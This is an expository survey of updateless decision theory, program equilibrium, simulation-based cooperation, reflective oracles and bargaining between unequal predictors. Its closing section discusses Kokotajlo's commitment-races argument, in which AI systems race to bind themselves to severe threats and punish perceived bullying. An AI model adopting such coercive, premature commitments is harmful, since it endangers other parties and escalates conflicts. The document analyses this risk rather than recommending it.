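Kosoy objected that if the agent is much more powerful than the predictor, one can't also assume that the predictor will be right at the start, because the agent can simulate the predictor and do the opposite of whatever it forecasts. Demski granted this but said that the agent has no motive to defy the forecast, so the predictor has no reason to expect it to. Both points seem correct. Together they mean that a weak predictor's accuracy depends partly on the agent, which has to learn that it does better by being predictable.

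Kosoy then described how her agent might learn this. The predictor sees the agent's internal state at the start of each round and tries to simulate the agent, which works unless the agent runs a program that needs more computation than the predictor has. The agent can learn an incomplete model in which the box will be full if the agent runs no such programs and takes one box. This model guarantees $1,000,000. The agent can also learn exactly how the forecast depends on its own state, but that model does not predict which state the agent will be in, so it guarantees only $1,000 and does not affect what the agent does. If the predictor can't be exploited, the agent converges to one-boxing. It has to treat thinking as an act with consequences, which the proof-based agents in Drescher's problem could not do. Demski's alternative was for the agent to practise on smaller problems until it noticed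 that some decisions work out better when made early, though it might notice too late.

### Three theories of learning agents

Demski presents policy selection partly as a replacement for asymptotic decision theory, which judges an agent by what it does in the limit of a sequence of problems. The agent considers "embedders", functions that describe how a choice enters the problem and what payoff results. Among the embedders that fit what actually happens, it optimistically relies on the one that predicts the highest payoff. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, this agent one-boxes against a slow predictor without needing to experiment. But because of its optimism, an agent that gets an electric shock whenever it presses a button may keep pressing, since some embedder always predicts a better result on the next turn. The theory also optimises each choice separately,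 so it does not naturally handle decisions that affect later ones.

Infra-Bayesianism develops Kosoy's incomplete models. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its lowest expected payoff across the set. Kosoy explained the motivation in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021): an agent has to be more complex than the hypotheses it works with, so it can't have a complete model of a world that contains itself or an exact predictor of itself. An incomplete hypothesis can still be true of such a world. Kosoy claims that the approach handles both Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. This claim is compatible with her earlier doubts about the mugging, because an agent may respond correctly to a hypothesis it could never have learned from experience.

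Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, also drop the assumption that a rational agent can perform every relevant calculation. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, which may include bets on digits of pi and games with other agents. Each hypothesis recommends actions and predicts the rewards for taking them. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations earn the high rewards they predict.

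This criterion seems to favour two-boxing against a slow predictor. Suppose the agent has settled on one-boxing, and a hypothesis recommends taking both boxes and promises $1,001,000. If the tests of this hypothesis are too rare and irregular for the predictor to foresee, the agent receives the promised amount each time, so the criterion requires the agent to follow the hypothesis. Once the agent regularly two-boxes, the predictor leaves box B empty, and a hypothesis that promises more than $1,000 for one-boxing fails its tests.

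| Theory | Setting | Guarantee | Predictor weaker than the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic decision theory | A sequence of separate decisions | Aims at the best choice in the limit, on problems it counts as fair | One-boxes |
| Infra-Bayesianism | A learner with incomplete hypotheses | In the long run, at least what a true, learnable hypothesis secures | One-boxes if the predictor learns from its choices, or if it learns that cheap thinking pays |
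| Bounded inductive rationality | Endless decisions with limited computation | Follows hypotheses that keep their promises under repeated tests | Seems to two-box if the predictor can't foresee the tests |

### Possibilities that were missing from the prior

An agent that fixes its policy early may have failed to think of something important. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty. An uncertain agent gives a possibility some probability, while an unaware agent has not conceived of it. They call an agent closed-minded if it keeps its plan when a new possibility occurs to it. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with if it had known of the possibility, and adopts the best plan still available under that prior. It does not update on having seen the evidence that brought the possibility to mind.

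The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. A predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if it dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare. A normal predictor forecasts her policy and responds as well as it can, so it swerves if she would dare whatever it does. Alice therefore plans to always dare and expects to get 0.

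Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some predictors might be "crazy" and dare whatever she does. If she should have given a crazy predictor a prior probability of p, the policy of always daring is worth −10p and that of swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, so swerving is better if p is above 1/10. If she thinks she should have given each type a probability of one half, always daring is worth −5, so she swerves.

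A normal predictor can exploit this by daring if it knows that daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve. Alice then gets −1, although the same predictor would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues define another version of open-mindedness, in which the agent keeps its old policy whenever a revision would make the agent exploitable in this way. They show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the best policy under its revised prior. They prefer the exploitable version because, under the alternative, Alice crashes into every crazy predictor by following a policy she no longer considers best.

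Commenters on *Open-minded updatelessness* pressed this point. One argued that revoking a commitment in any way gives up value in Chicken, and that Alice should instead reserve some probability from the start for opponents she has not thought of. The reply was that she can do so, but still has to decide what to do when a specific possibility occurs to her. Another critic, who had written about races to commit, objected that opponents can now gain by acting crazily, because doing so changes observers' priors. The co-authors replied that this only gives opponents a reason to reveal possibilities that the agent would have wanted to know about anyway. But the revelation is worth −1 to Alice whenever her opponent is normal, so whether open-mindedness is beneficial overall depends on how common crazy opponents really are.

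Mathematical facts are harder still, because an agent may first think of a statement at the same moment it sees the proof. To be open-minded, it would have to work out what probability it should have given the statement without the proof. The paper concedes that nobody knows how to set such priors, but notes that every theory with a logical prior has this problem.

### When to stop paying

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, extends the idea from missing possibilities to bad priors. He imagines a predictor that returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, it would have paid $10,000 every week. If the utility of money is linear, the decision is the same each week, and an updateless agent pays forever. Many people who would pay in the first week will feel foolish by the hundredth, especially if the predictor uses a digit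 of pi instead of a coin.

As a second example, suppose an agent starts with a broad prior, as it must in order to learn. It gives a 1% probability to being born in Lizard World, where lizards give $1,000,000 to anyone whose policy elsewhere is to refuse muggings. Refusing is then worth $10,000, while paying in an ordinary mugging on Earth is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900. The agent therefore refuses on Earth, even though it has long known that the lizards do not exist. People who claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging are assuming that the prior contains nothing like this.

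Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning. The agent remains updateless, but its prior slowly incorporates its past observations, so it eventually takes each one into account. It can still pay in muggings that use fresh coins, but it eventually stops paying in the weekly mugging. Policy selection has the same effect for mathematics. If a predictor used the same digit in every round, an agent with a growing f would pay until its early market could calculate the digit, and then refuse.

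An agent that updates this way would sometimes want to replace itself with one that does not. Demski answers that reflective consistency is worth having only if the agent trusts its prior, and that an agent with a broad, ignorant prior might replace itself anyway. He imagines an AI that knows human values perfectly but is unsure which of two priors humans have. If using the wrong prior would lead to disaster by human standards, the designers would want the AI to find out which prior humans have and use it, rather than follow a compromise between the two forever. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior to endorse. This is a good reason for an agent to revise a prior it does not trust, but it does not explain why the agent should stop paying when it is sure the coin was fair.

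For that case Demski suggests that the possible worlds might bargain over the policy, so that the size of the total loss matters. Suppose the predictor will come five times, the agent starts with $500, and the bargain maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails. If it pays k times, the product is

(500 + 10,000k) × (500 − 100k).

This is 4,200,000 for one payment, 6,150,000 for two, 6,100,000 for three and 0 for five, so the agent pays twice and then stops. Demski calls the idea hand-wavy. The agent in the world where the coin lands tails has no reason to join a bargain about this mugging alone, because it would only lose.

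Replies to the post show that the term has broadened. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, someone who co-wrote the 2023 proposal recalls that they meant an agent to revise its prior only when it conceived of new possibilities or changed its principles for setting priors. Demski's condition also allows revision in response to ordinary observations, after a delay. A commenter in December 2025, apparently Kosoy, agrees that no agent can both learn and be perfectly faithful to its prior. The commenter proposes that agents follow their prior about physical events but learn about logic, as a condition on long-run regret would require. Such an agent would keep paying in problems that depend on a coin toss but eventually stop paying in those that depend on a digit of pi. The commenter expects this condition to imply something like Eventual Learning, but leaves the proof to future work.

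## Several updateless agents that must coordinate

An updateless agent that faces a predictor only has to choose its own policy. If a second agent is choosing a policy at the same time, the best policy for each may depend on what the other chooses. This makes coordination difficult even when both agents run the same program and have the same goal.

### Two copies with different labels

In an example of Wei Dai's, a predictor copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing otherwise.

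In Dai's original version of UDT, the agent looks at its number and considers what would follow from each output it could give for that number. Copy 1 therefore needs to know what copy 2 would do if copy 1 chose A. Both run the same program S, so copy 1 must work out what S(1) = A implies about S(2).

- Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. The copies then always match, and they get nothing.
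- Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both options now look worth $10, so copy 1 might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, and they get nothing.

Dai's repaired version, UDT1.1, sets the number aside and chooses the whole map from numbers to options. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a map f as

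EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible courses of events E. M(f, E) is the weight that the agent gives to E if it implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the map with the highest value, then looks up the entry for the number it received.

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

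The last two maps tie, so the agent needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the alphabetically first map. Both copies run the same program and so use the same rule. Copy 1 therefore chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and each gets $10. If each copy broke the tie with its own coin toss, they would pick different maps half the time and each get $5 on average.

The original UDT could also solve this problem if the agent started with suitable beliefs, such as that A leads to $10 for copy 1, B leads to $10 for copy 2, and the other answers lead to nothing. Each copy would then choose correctly, and the beliefs would turn out to be true. But whoever supplied these beliefs would already have worked out the joint plan, whereas UDT1.1 finds the plan itself.

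Choosing a whole map from inputs to actions matters whenever the copies can receive different information. Suppose Alice and Bob run the same program in separate rooms. An experimenter tells each of them which of two buttons to press, and the instructions may differ. Each wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. An agent that considers only the instruction "press 1" can't work out what obeying is worth, because that depends on what it would do on hearing "press 2". An agent that compares maps finds that obeying both instructions is best.

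A game in Schwarz's *A puzzle for causal decision theory* shows that the labels are valuable in themselves. Two players each choose option 1 or option 2. They get 2 each if their choices differ, 1 each if both choose option 2, and nothing if both choose option 1. If they are perfect duplicates in identical surroundings in a deterministic world, their choices can't differ, so the best they can do is both choose option 2 and get 1 each. If each had an independent source of randomness, they could choose option 1 a third of the time and average 4/3 each. With labels and a shared rule, they would get 2 each.

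The copies in these games have the same preferences, but that is not enough for them to coordinate. Dai (2002) noted in a mailing-list message that copies of one person need game theory when their decisions interact. UDT1.1 handles such cases by making one decision for all the copies, which works only if they all run the same program.

### Different programs, different conventions

Suppose the predictor uses the labels ♠ and ♣ and the two agents have different source code. One agent sorts suits alphabetically, so it chooses A if its label is ♣ and B if it is ♠. The other uses the bridge ranking, which puts spades first, so it chooses A for ♠ and B for ♣. If the first agent gets ♣ and the second gets ♠, both choose A. If the labels are swapped, both choose B. They get nothing in either case, although either map would work if both agents used it. They could avoid this by talking beforehand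 or reading each other's code, provided they also agreed on whose convention to use.

Agents also have difficulty when they can't tell whom they are facing. In a group of ten agents, nine follow FDT and one follows CDT. They all know these numbers, but not which agent is which. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, which gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and gives a lone defector 3. Each FDT agent treats its choice as the choice of all nine. Cooperating yields an expected 8/9 × 2, or about 1.78, and defecting yields 1, so they all cooperate. The CDT agent always meets a cooperator, so it gets 3 by defecting.

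The CDT agent would lose by converting, since it would then get 2. This doesn't show that the other nine are making a mistake, because they would do worse if they all defected. But an agent can profit from not being correlated with the others, and it must avoid handing its decisions to a program that is correlated with them.

Dai concluded from the labelled copies that correlations between decisions can hardly be expected to produce a fair outcome between agents with different code and aims, since they don't ensure a good outcome even for copies of one agent. He suggested working in the opposite direction, by specifying a fair way to merge preferences while also finding out how to get agents to join.

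### Cooperation by proof

The nine FDT agents could protect themselves if they could see who they were facing. In a program game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but J. V. Howard and R. P. McAfee had found the simplest example in the 1980s. Their program, now called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1.

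Two copies of CliqueBot stop cooperating if one programmer adds a space to the code. Simulating the other program would be more flexible, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues replace the simulation with a search for proofs in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*. Their program FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the other program cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

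Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if their code differs. Without the theorem, mutual defection would also seem possible, since each FairBot would be responding correctly to the other.

1. The second FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the first does, so PA proves □A → B. In the same way, PA proves □B → A.
2. Together these give (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
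4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The programmers may use different languages, and even different formal theories, as long as the theories have enough in common to support the argument. In Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld cites a 2019 result by Andrew Critch that extends the argument to programs that check only proofs up to some sufficient length. The two programs can have different length limits.

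FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so forgoes a payoff of 3. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program defects against a program that always defects. For this proof it uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the axiom to analyse FairBot, which defects against an unconditional defector only because PA doesn't prove that the defector cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

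Whether an agent should exploit CooperateBot depends on who wrote the program and why, which its code doesn't reveal. LaVictoire and colleagues compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but doesn't. Nobody would reward the virus by infecting friends. But Oesterheld pointed out that a clever opponent might choose at random from a list of programs. The list could start with CooperateBot, followed by a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot, and so on. An agent that exploits CooperateBot can lose more than it gains against such an opponent.

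### The order of the search decides who gains

The proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other doesn't use the fact that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. As Oesterheld told Filan, one can therefore swap the names of the actions, and the proof still works. Two programs that defect if they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, will both defect. Both programs end up taking whichever action they try to prove the other will take, so the programmers have to make them search for a proof of cooperation.

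In the prisoner's dilemma, both players agree on which result that is, but in the following game they don't. Row and Column each choose X or Y, and each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays X | Column plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays X** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both players want to match, but Row prefers to match on X and Column on Y. Suppose each submits a program like FairBot. An "X-first" program plays X if PA proves that the other program plays X, and otherwise plays Y. A "Y-first" program is the same with X and Y swapped.

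If both programs are X-first, the argument by Löb's theorem applies, so both play X and Row gets 3. If both are Y-first, both play Y and Column gets 3. Now suppose Row's program is X-first and Column's is Y-first, so each program first tries for its owner's preferred outcome. Row's program plays X only if PA proves that Column's program plays X. But Column's program plays X only if its own search fails, and PA can't prove that any search for a PA proof fails, since it would then prove its own consistency. So Row's search fails, and Column's fails for the same reason. Row's program then plays Y and Column's plays X, and both players get nothing.

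The same thing happens if each program looks for the other player's favourite. Both searches fail, Row's program plays X, Column's plays Y, and again they get nothing. So the programmers' choice of search order has these payoffs:

| | Column's program is X-first | Column's program is Y-first |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's program is X-first** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row's program is Y-first** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

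The programs can read each other's code and prove theorems about it, but the programmers still face the original game, which they wanted the programs to solve.

If Row submits an X-first program, Column can submit one that always plays Y. Row's search then fails, its program falls back on Y, and Column gets 3. So two X-first programs coordinate on X but are not a program equilibrium. Row can respond with a program that always plays X, but if Column still always plays Y, both get nothing. Such commitments become more one-sided when one player is better at predicting the other.

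### Treating the other policy as fixed or as dependent

Suppose Row treats Column's choice as given and thinks Column will play X with probability p. Then X is worth 3p to Row and Y is worth 1 − p, so Row should play X if p is above 1/4. If Row has no idea what Column will do and sets p at 1/2, it plays X. If Column is equally uncertain about Row, it plays Y, and both get nothing.

Row could instead treat Column's choice as dependent on Row's. If Column can predict Row's choice and responds as well as it can, Row gets 3 from X and 1 from Y, so Row plays X. But Column can make the same assumption about Row and play Y, in which case both again get nothing. If each waits to adapt to the other's choice, neither reaches a decision.

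The same question separated CDT from FDT in the twin prisoner's dilemma. None of the three models specifies what an agent should suppose about a program that is neither a copy of itself nor a plain predictor.

In the program model, Column's code is part of Row's world program, so Row can use any dependence it can prove. But Column's code also searches for proofs about Row, so what Row can prove depends partly on how both programs search. In the graph model, the modeller decides whether to draw an arrow from Row's algorithm to Column's action. In provability logic, the two agents' formulas have only one solution, but it depends on the search orders in those formulas, and the players in the matching game disagreed about the search orders.

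Choosing a policy before any observation makes the difficulty worse in one respect. Row and Column can now each choose a policy that specifies a response to every program the other might submit. Each can therefore reward some of the other's policies and punish the rest, so many more pairs of policies are stable.

Updateless agents may also disagree about whether a deal benefits them. Suppose Row and Column can agree in advance on a transfer that depends on some event. If the event happens, Row gives up 1 and Column gains 3. If it doesn't, Column gives up 1 and Row gains 3. If both think the event is 50% likely, each expects to gain 1. But if Row's prior probability for the event is 90%, Row expects 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6 and refuses, even though Column still expects both to gain.

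Different priors can also lead both agents to expect a profit from a bet that only transfers money between them. If Row thinks the event 90% likely and Column thinks it 10% likely, each expects to win $80 from an even bet of $100. Ordinary agents with different priors may come to agree as they see the same evidence, but updateless agents keep evaluating their policies by their original priors, so shared evidence doesn't settle which deals between them are fair. If their priors also cover mathematical claims, they can disagree about deals that depend on a digit of pi.

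### What programs can make stable

Programs that compare source code can sustain a wide range of deals. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state Tennenholtz's result that a program equilibrium can produce a set of payoffs if and only if the payoffs are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of independent strategies produces them, and individually rational if each player gets at least the amount that the others could hold her to by punishing her.

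Oesterheld illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can either take $1 or give the other player $3. If both give, each gets $3, and if both take, each gets $1. One pair of programs can make mutual giving stable, but another pair can stabilize a deal in which Column always gives and Row gives only 60% of the time. Row then gets 3 + 0.4 × 1 = $3.40 on average, and Column gets 0.6 × 3 = $1.80. If Column submits any other program, Row's program always takes, and Column gets at most $1. Row could give as little as a third of the time, which would leave Column with exactly $1.

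Both the equal deal and the 60% deal are efficient, because no other deal would improve one player's payoff without reducing the other's. Program equilibrium therefore permits good outcomes that ordinary play doesn't, but it doesn't select one of them, and it also permits mutual taking. Researchers usually look for equilibria that are efficient and that survive small changes in the code, but these criteria don't rule out the 60% deal.

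### Programs that simulate each other

Proofs are hard to find if the other program is, say, a large neural network. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that uses simulation instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the chain ends. With ε at 1%, this takes about 99 nested simulations on average.

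The program makes cooperation stable for the same reason that tit for tat does in a repeated game. In the version where each player can take $1 or give the other $3, a player who takes with probability q gains q dollars. But the other program detects this in simulation and also takes with probability (1 − ε)q, which costs her 3(1 − ε)q dollars, so taking loses her money overall if ε is below two thirds. The program also cooperates with a simple proof-based program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates".

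The outcomes a player can enforce depend on how many times it can simulate the other player. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second. Sending doubles the money, and the second player either returns $4 and keeps $2 or keeps all $6. The first player's program might simulate the second once and send the money if the simulation returns $4. But the second player can then keep everything with probability q and expect (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars. At q = 1/4, this is $2.25, which is more than the $2 it gets by always returning $4. If the first player's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, the second player expects (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) dollars. This is never more than $2, so always returning $4 is stable.

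With three players, if each program simulates both of the others, the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, a program makes its opening move. Otherwise, it simulates every program on the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front, then responds to their simulated moves. Each simulation starts closer to the first number below ε, so the process always ends. In effect, the programs simulate a repeated game and then play its last round.

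With shared randomness, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the punishment level. They allow about as wide a range of outcomes as programs that compare source code, so they don't determine which outcome occurs either. The players must also coordinate on using this method. Oesterheld acknowledged that the exact correspondence with a repeated game depends on all players using the same random sequence and the same ε, though the programs still halt if the values of ε differ.

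Without shared randomness, simulation permits fewer outcomes and can rule out the fair one. In an example with three pirates and 30 gold pieces, each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If one or two defect and the rest cooperate, each defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If all three defect, only the first two in numerical order get 14.
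- If two or more hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the remaining pirate does.
- A single lawyer cannot stop a defector. If nobody defects, a pirate who hires the only lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.

Two pirates can therefore hold the third to 9 by both hiring lawyers, so 10 each is individually rational. But suppose pirate 1 uses private random numbers to defect three quarters of the time. The other two simulate her with their own random numbers, so each detects a defection with a probability of at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what she actually does. If they hire lawyers whenever they detect one, both do so in at most 9/16 of cases. Pirate 1 gets 9 in those cases and averages 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 10 = 13 in the rest, so her overall average is at least 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead, she still averages at least 10.66.

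Cooper and colleagues prove that this failure extends beyond their own programs. Without shared randomness, no programs that learn about each other only by simulation can make full cooperation among the pirates stable, as long as they don't punish others by refusing to halt. The even split is the only efficient symmetric outcome, so limiting the programs to simulation removes the outcome the pirates would most naturally agree on.

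### A shared oracle

Reflective oracles avoid the endless chain of simulations in another way. A reflective oracle answers whether a randomising program gives a certain output with probability above p, and the program may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

That permission to answer randomly prevents a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more than 50% likely to output "heads", then outputs "tails" if the answer is yes and "heads" if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs each word with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed.

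Two agents with access to such an oracle can each calculate a best response to the other without simulating it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* to solve an old problem about learning in games. A player can learn to predict the others if its initial hypotheses include their actual strategies. But the others are also learning and responding, so the set of hypotheses must include best responses to beliefs about the set itself. Wyeth and colleagues construct such a set, which also contains every computable strategy.

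In a known repeated game, players with beliefs over this set converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy. A related result holds in unknown games for players who repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and act on it. An ordinary program can approximate a suitable oracle, although it can't compute how close the approximation is.

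A reflective oracle selects an outcome in the sense that every program consults the same oracle and gets consistent answers, but its definition permits many sets of answers. If two programs each cooperate with the probability that the other does, an oracle could consistently have both cooperate or both defect. In the matching game, three outcomes are consistent when each player responds as well as it can to the other: both play X, both play Y, or each plays its own favourite with probability 3/4. In the last case, each averages only 0.75, less than the worse-off player gets when they match. The outcome depends on which set of answers the oracle contains, and the theory gives no reason for it to contain one rather than another.

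Players' starting beliefs can also greatly affect how long they cooperate, even when each player responds sensibly to those beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues describe players in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma who consider only strategies that cooperate until some round and respond to any defection by defecting forever. A player who thinks the other will very probably defect in round 50 may do best to defect in round 49.

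In this framework, each player treats the others' strategies as part of an environment that doesn't depend on its own strategy. A player's actions can affect what the others do later, but not which strategies they follow. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, such players defect even if they are certain to make the same choice, so the framework treats dependence as CDT does.

The framework also can't model an advantage in computing power. The players share the same reflective oracle, though a strategy can ignore it, and a player gets an answer about another's choice at once, however long that choice would take to simulate. The framework therefore can't represent the asymmetry in Drescher's problem, where the agent loses because it can calculate the prediction while the predictor can only reason about the agent in general terms.

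## A demand game between a strong predictor and a weak one

Slepnev devised a two-player game that combines the unequal computing power of Drescher's problem with the equilibrium selection of the matching game. Soares and Fallenstein present it among the drawbacks of proof-based UDT. One player is a human, and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate her completely. Each player writes down an integer from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both receive nothing.

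The human cannot simulate the agent, but she has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, because 1 is the most it can still get. She writes 9, the agent foresees this and writes 1, and she leaves with $9. She doesn't write 10 because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0.

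Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that being a better predictor can harm an agent. The human cannot predict the agent in detail, and this seems to give her an "epistemic high ground", as if she had moved first.

### Why the better predictor loses

The agent's number depends on the human's, but she chooses hers using only a general argument about how such agents reason. When the agent compares its options, her 9 is already fixed, like the forecast in Drescher's problem. A proof-based agent can prove that she writes 9, so it can also prove that any policy that leads it to write more than 1 pays $0.

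*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* limits demands to the integers from 0 to 3, and the relevant choice is between 1 and 2. Each payoff pair lists the human's payoff first.

| | Agent writes 1 | Agent writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human writes 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Human writes 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Readers pointed out that, despite the post's title, the game is closer to Chicken. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, but here the best response to a demand of 2 is to demand 1. An all-knowing driver loses at Chicken for the same reason, because it knows when its opponent will not swerve and then has to swerve itself.

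One reader objected that the human has only made a move, not a commitment. The reply was that being predictable has the same effect as a binding commitment, because it removes options the other player would otherwise have to consider. She might as well have written her number, shown it to the agent and left the room. The agent need not be a perfect predictor. If it foresees her number with probability q, writing 2 earns her 2q on average and writing 1 earns her 1, so she should write 2 whenever q is above one half.

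Another reader asked why the agent does not turn itself into a program that always writes 9. The change helps only if the human learns of it before she chooses, because she will then write 1. If she has already settled on 9, both get nothing.

### Refusing large demands

The agent could instead ensure that neither player is paid whenever the human demands more than 5. It can do this without predicting anyone by always writing 5, since 5 plus anything larger exceeds 10. A human who understands this and wants money will also write 5.

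Whether the policy helps the agent depends on how many opponents adapt to it. For illustration, suppose every opponent writes 9 against an agent that concedes. Against an agent that refuses, a share p of opponents adapt and write 5, and the rest still write 9.

| Agent's policy | Against an opponent who adapts | Against one who does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede (answer 9 with 1) | $1 | $1 | $1 |
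| Refuse (always write 5) | $5 | $0 | $5p |

Refusing is better if 5p is more than 1, which means p is more than 1/5. If half the opponents adapt, refusing earns $2.50 on average, but if only a tenth do, it earns 50 cents.

The agent can lower this threshold by refusing only some of the time. Suppose it concedes to demands above 5 with probability 1/2. An opponent who writes 9 then expects $4.50, which is less than the $5 she could have by adapting. The agent earns 5p + (1 − p)/2 on average, which is more than $1 once p exceeds 1/9. Conceding slightly more often lowers the threshold further, but never below 1/10, because an opponent gains nothing by adapting if the agent concedes with probability 5/9 or more. However, opponents have to recognise how likely the agent is to concede, which may be harder than recognising a flat refusal.

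None of the models supplies p. As in the matching game, each model contains one particular opponent, and the modeller has already decided whether that opponent adapts. An updateless agent could take p from its prior, but the prior would then determine its choice, and none of the models specifies which prior it should have.

The agent's policy can also change p. If the agent believes that fewer than a tenth of its opponents would adapt, it does best to concede to all of them, because refusing even some of the time doesn't raise its expected winnings. Those who would have adapted then get $9 instead of $5, so opponents gain as a group from being unable to adapt.

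### Committing before thinking

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) generalises this incentive. He considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences, and so ignore whether their current options result from someone's bad behaviour. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Concern for reputation usually restrains them, as when a child keeps her lunch money because handing it over would invite more bullying, but it may not be enough when the stakes are high.

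Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. An agent is first if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, and the other learns of the commitment before choosing. In Slepnev's game the human is first in this sense, even though both players may write at the same moment. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit before they have thought for long or learned much about each other.

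If both do so, their commitments can clash. Two players who each resolve to write 9 both get nothing, like two drivers in Chicken who both throw out their steering wheels. This can happen even when both players mean well. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying severely but use different standards of a fair demand. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

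These standards can conflict. Suppose two parties divide $10, but the second has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives each $5, because that division maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first party $6.67 and the second $3.33, so each gets two thirds of the most it could get. If the first insists on $6.67 and the second on $5, they demand $11.67 in total, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

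Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent also has to decide how long to think before doing it. The same choice arises in early policy selection, but there choosing too soon is harmful only because of the agent's own errors. Here, waiting can also hurt the agent, because other agents may commit in the meantime.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that no intelligent agent would make such a foolish commitment. He replies that agents would collectively be better off if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing earlier, when it knows less. They may therefore commit before they are wise enough to see the problem. A second objection is that devastating threats are rare among people. He answers that a program can bind itself by altering its code, that its commitments may be more credible than a person's, and that people do make such threats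 where no authority restrains them. A third objection is that an agent gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would accept many other silly arguments for haste, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is right but would not rely on it.

These replies show that a race is possible, but not how likely it is, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is large. His argument depends on agents that give in to any credible threat. An agent that always writes 5 does not give in, and if enough opponents know this, they gain nothing by racing to write 9. But always writing 5 is also a commitment, and it does well only if p is high enough.

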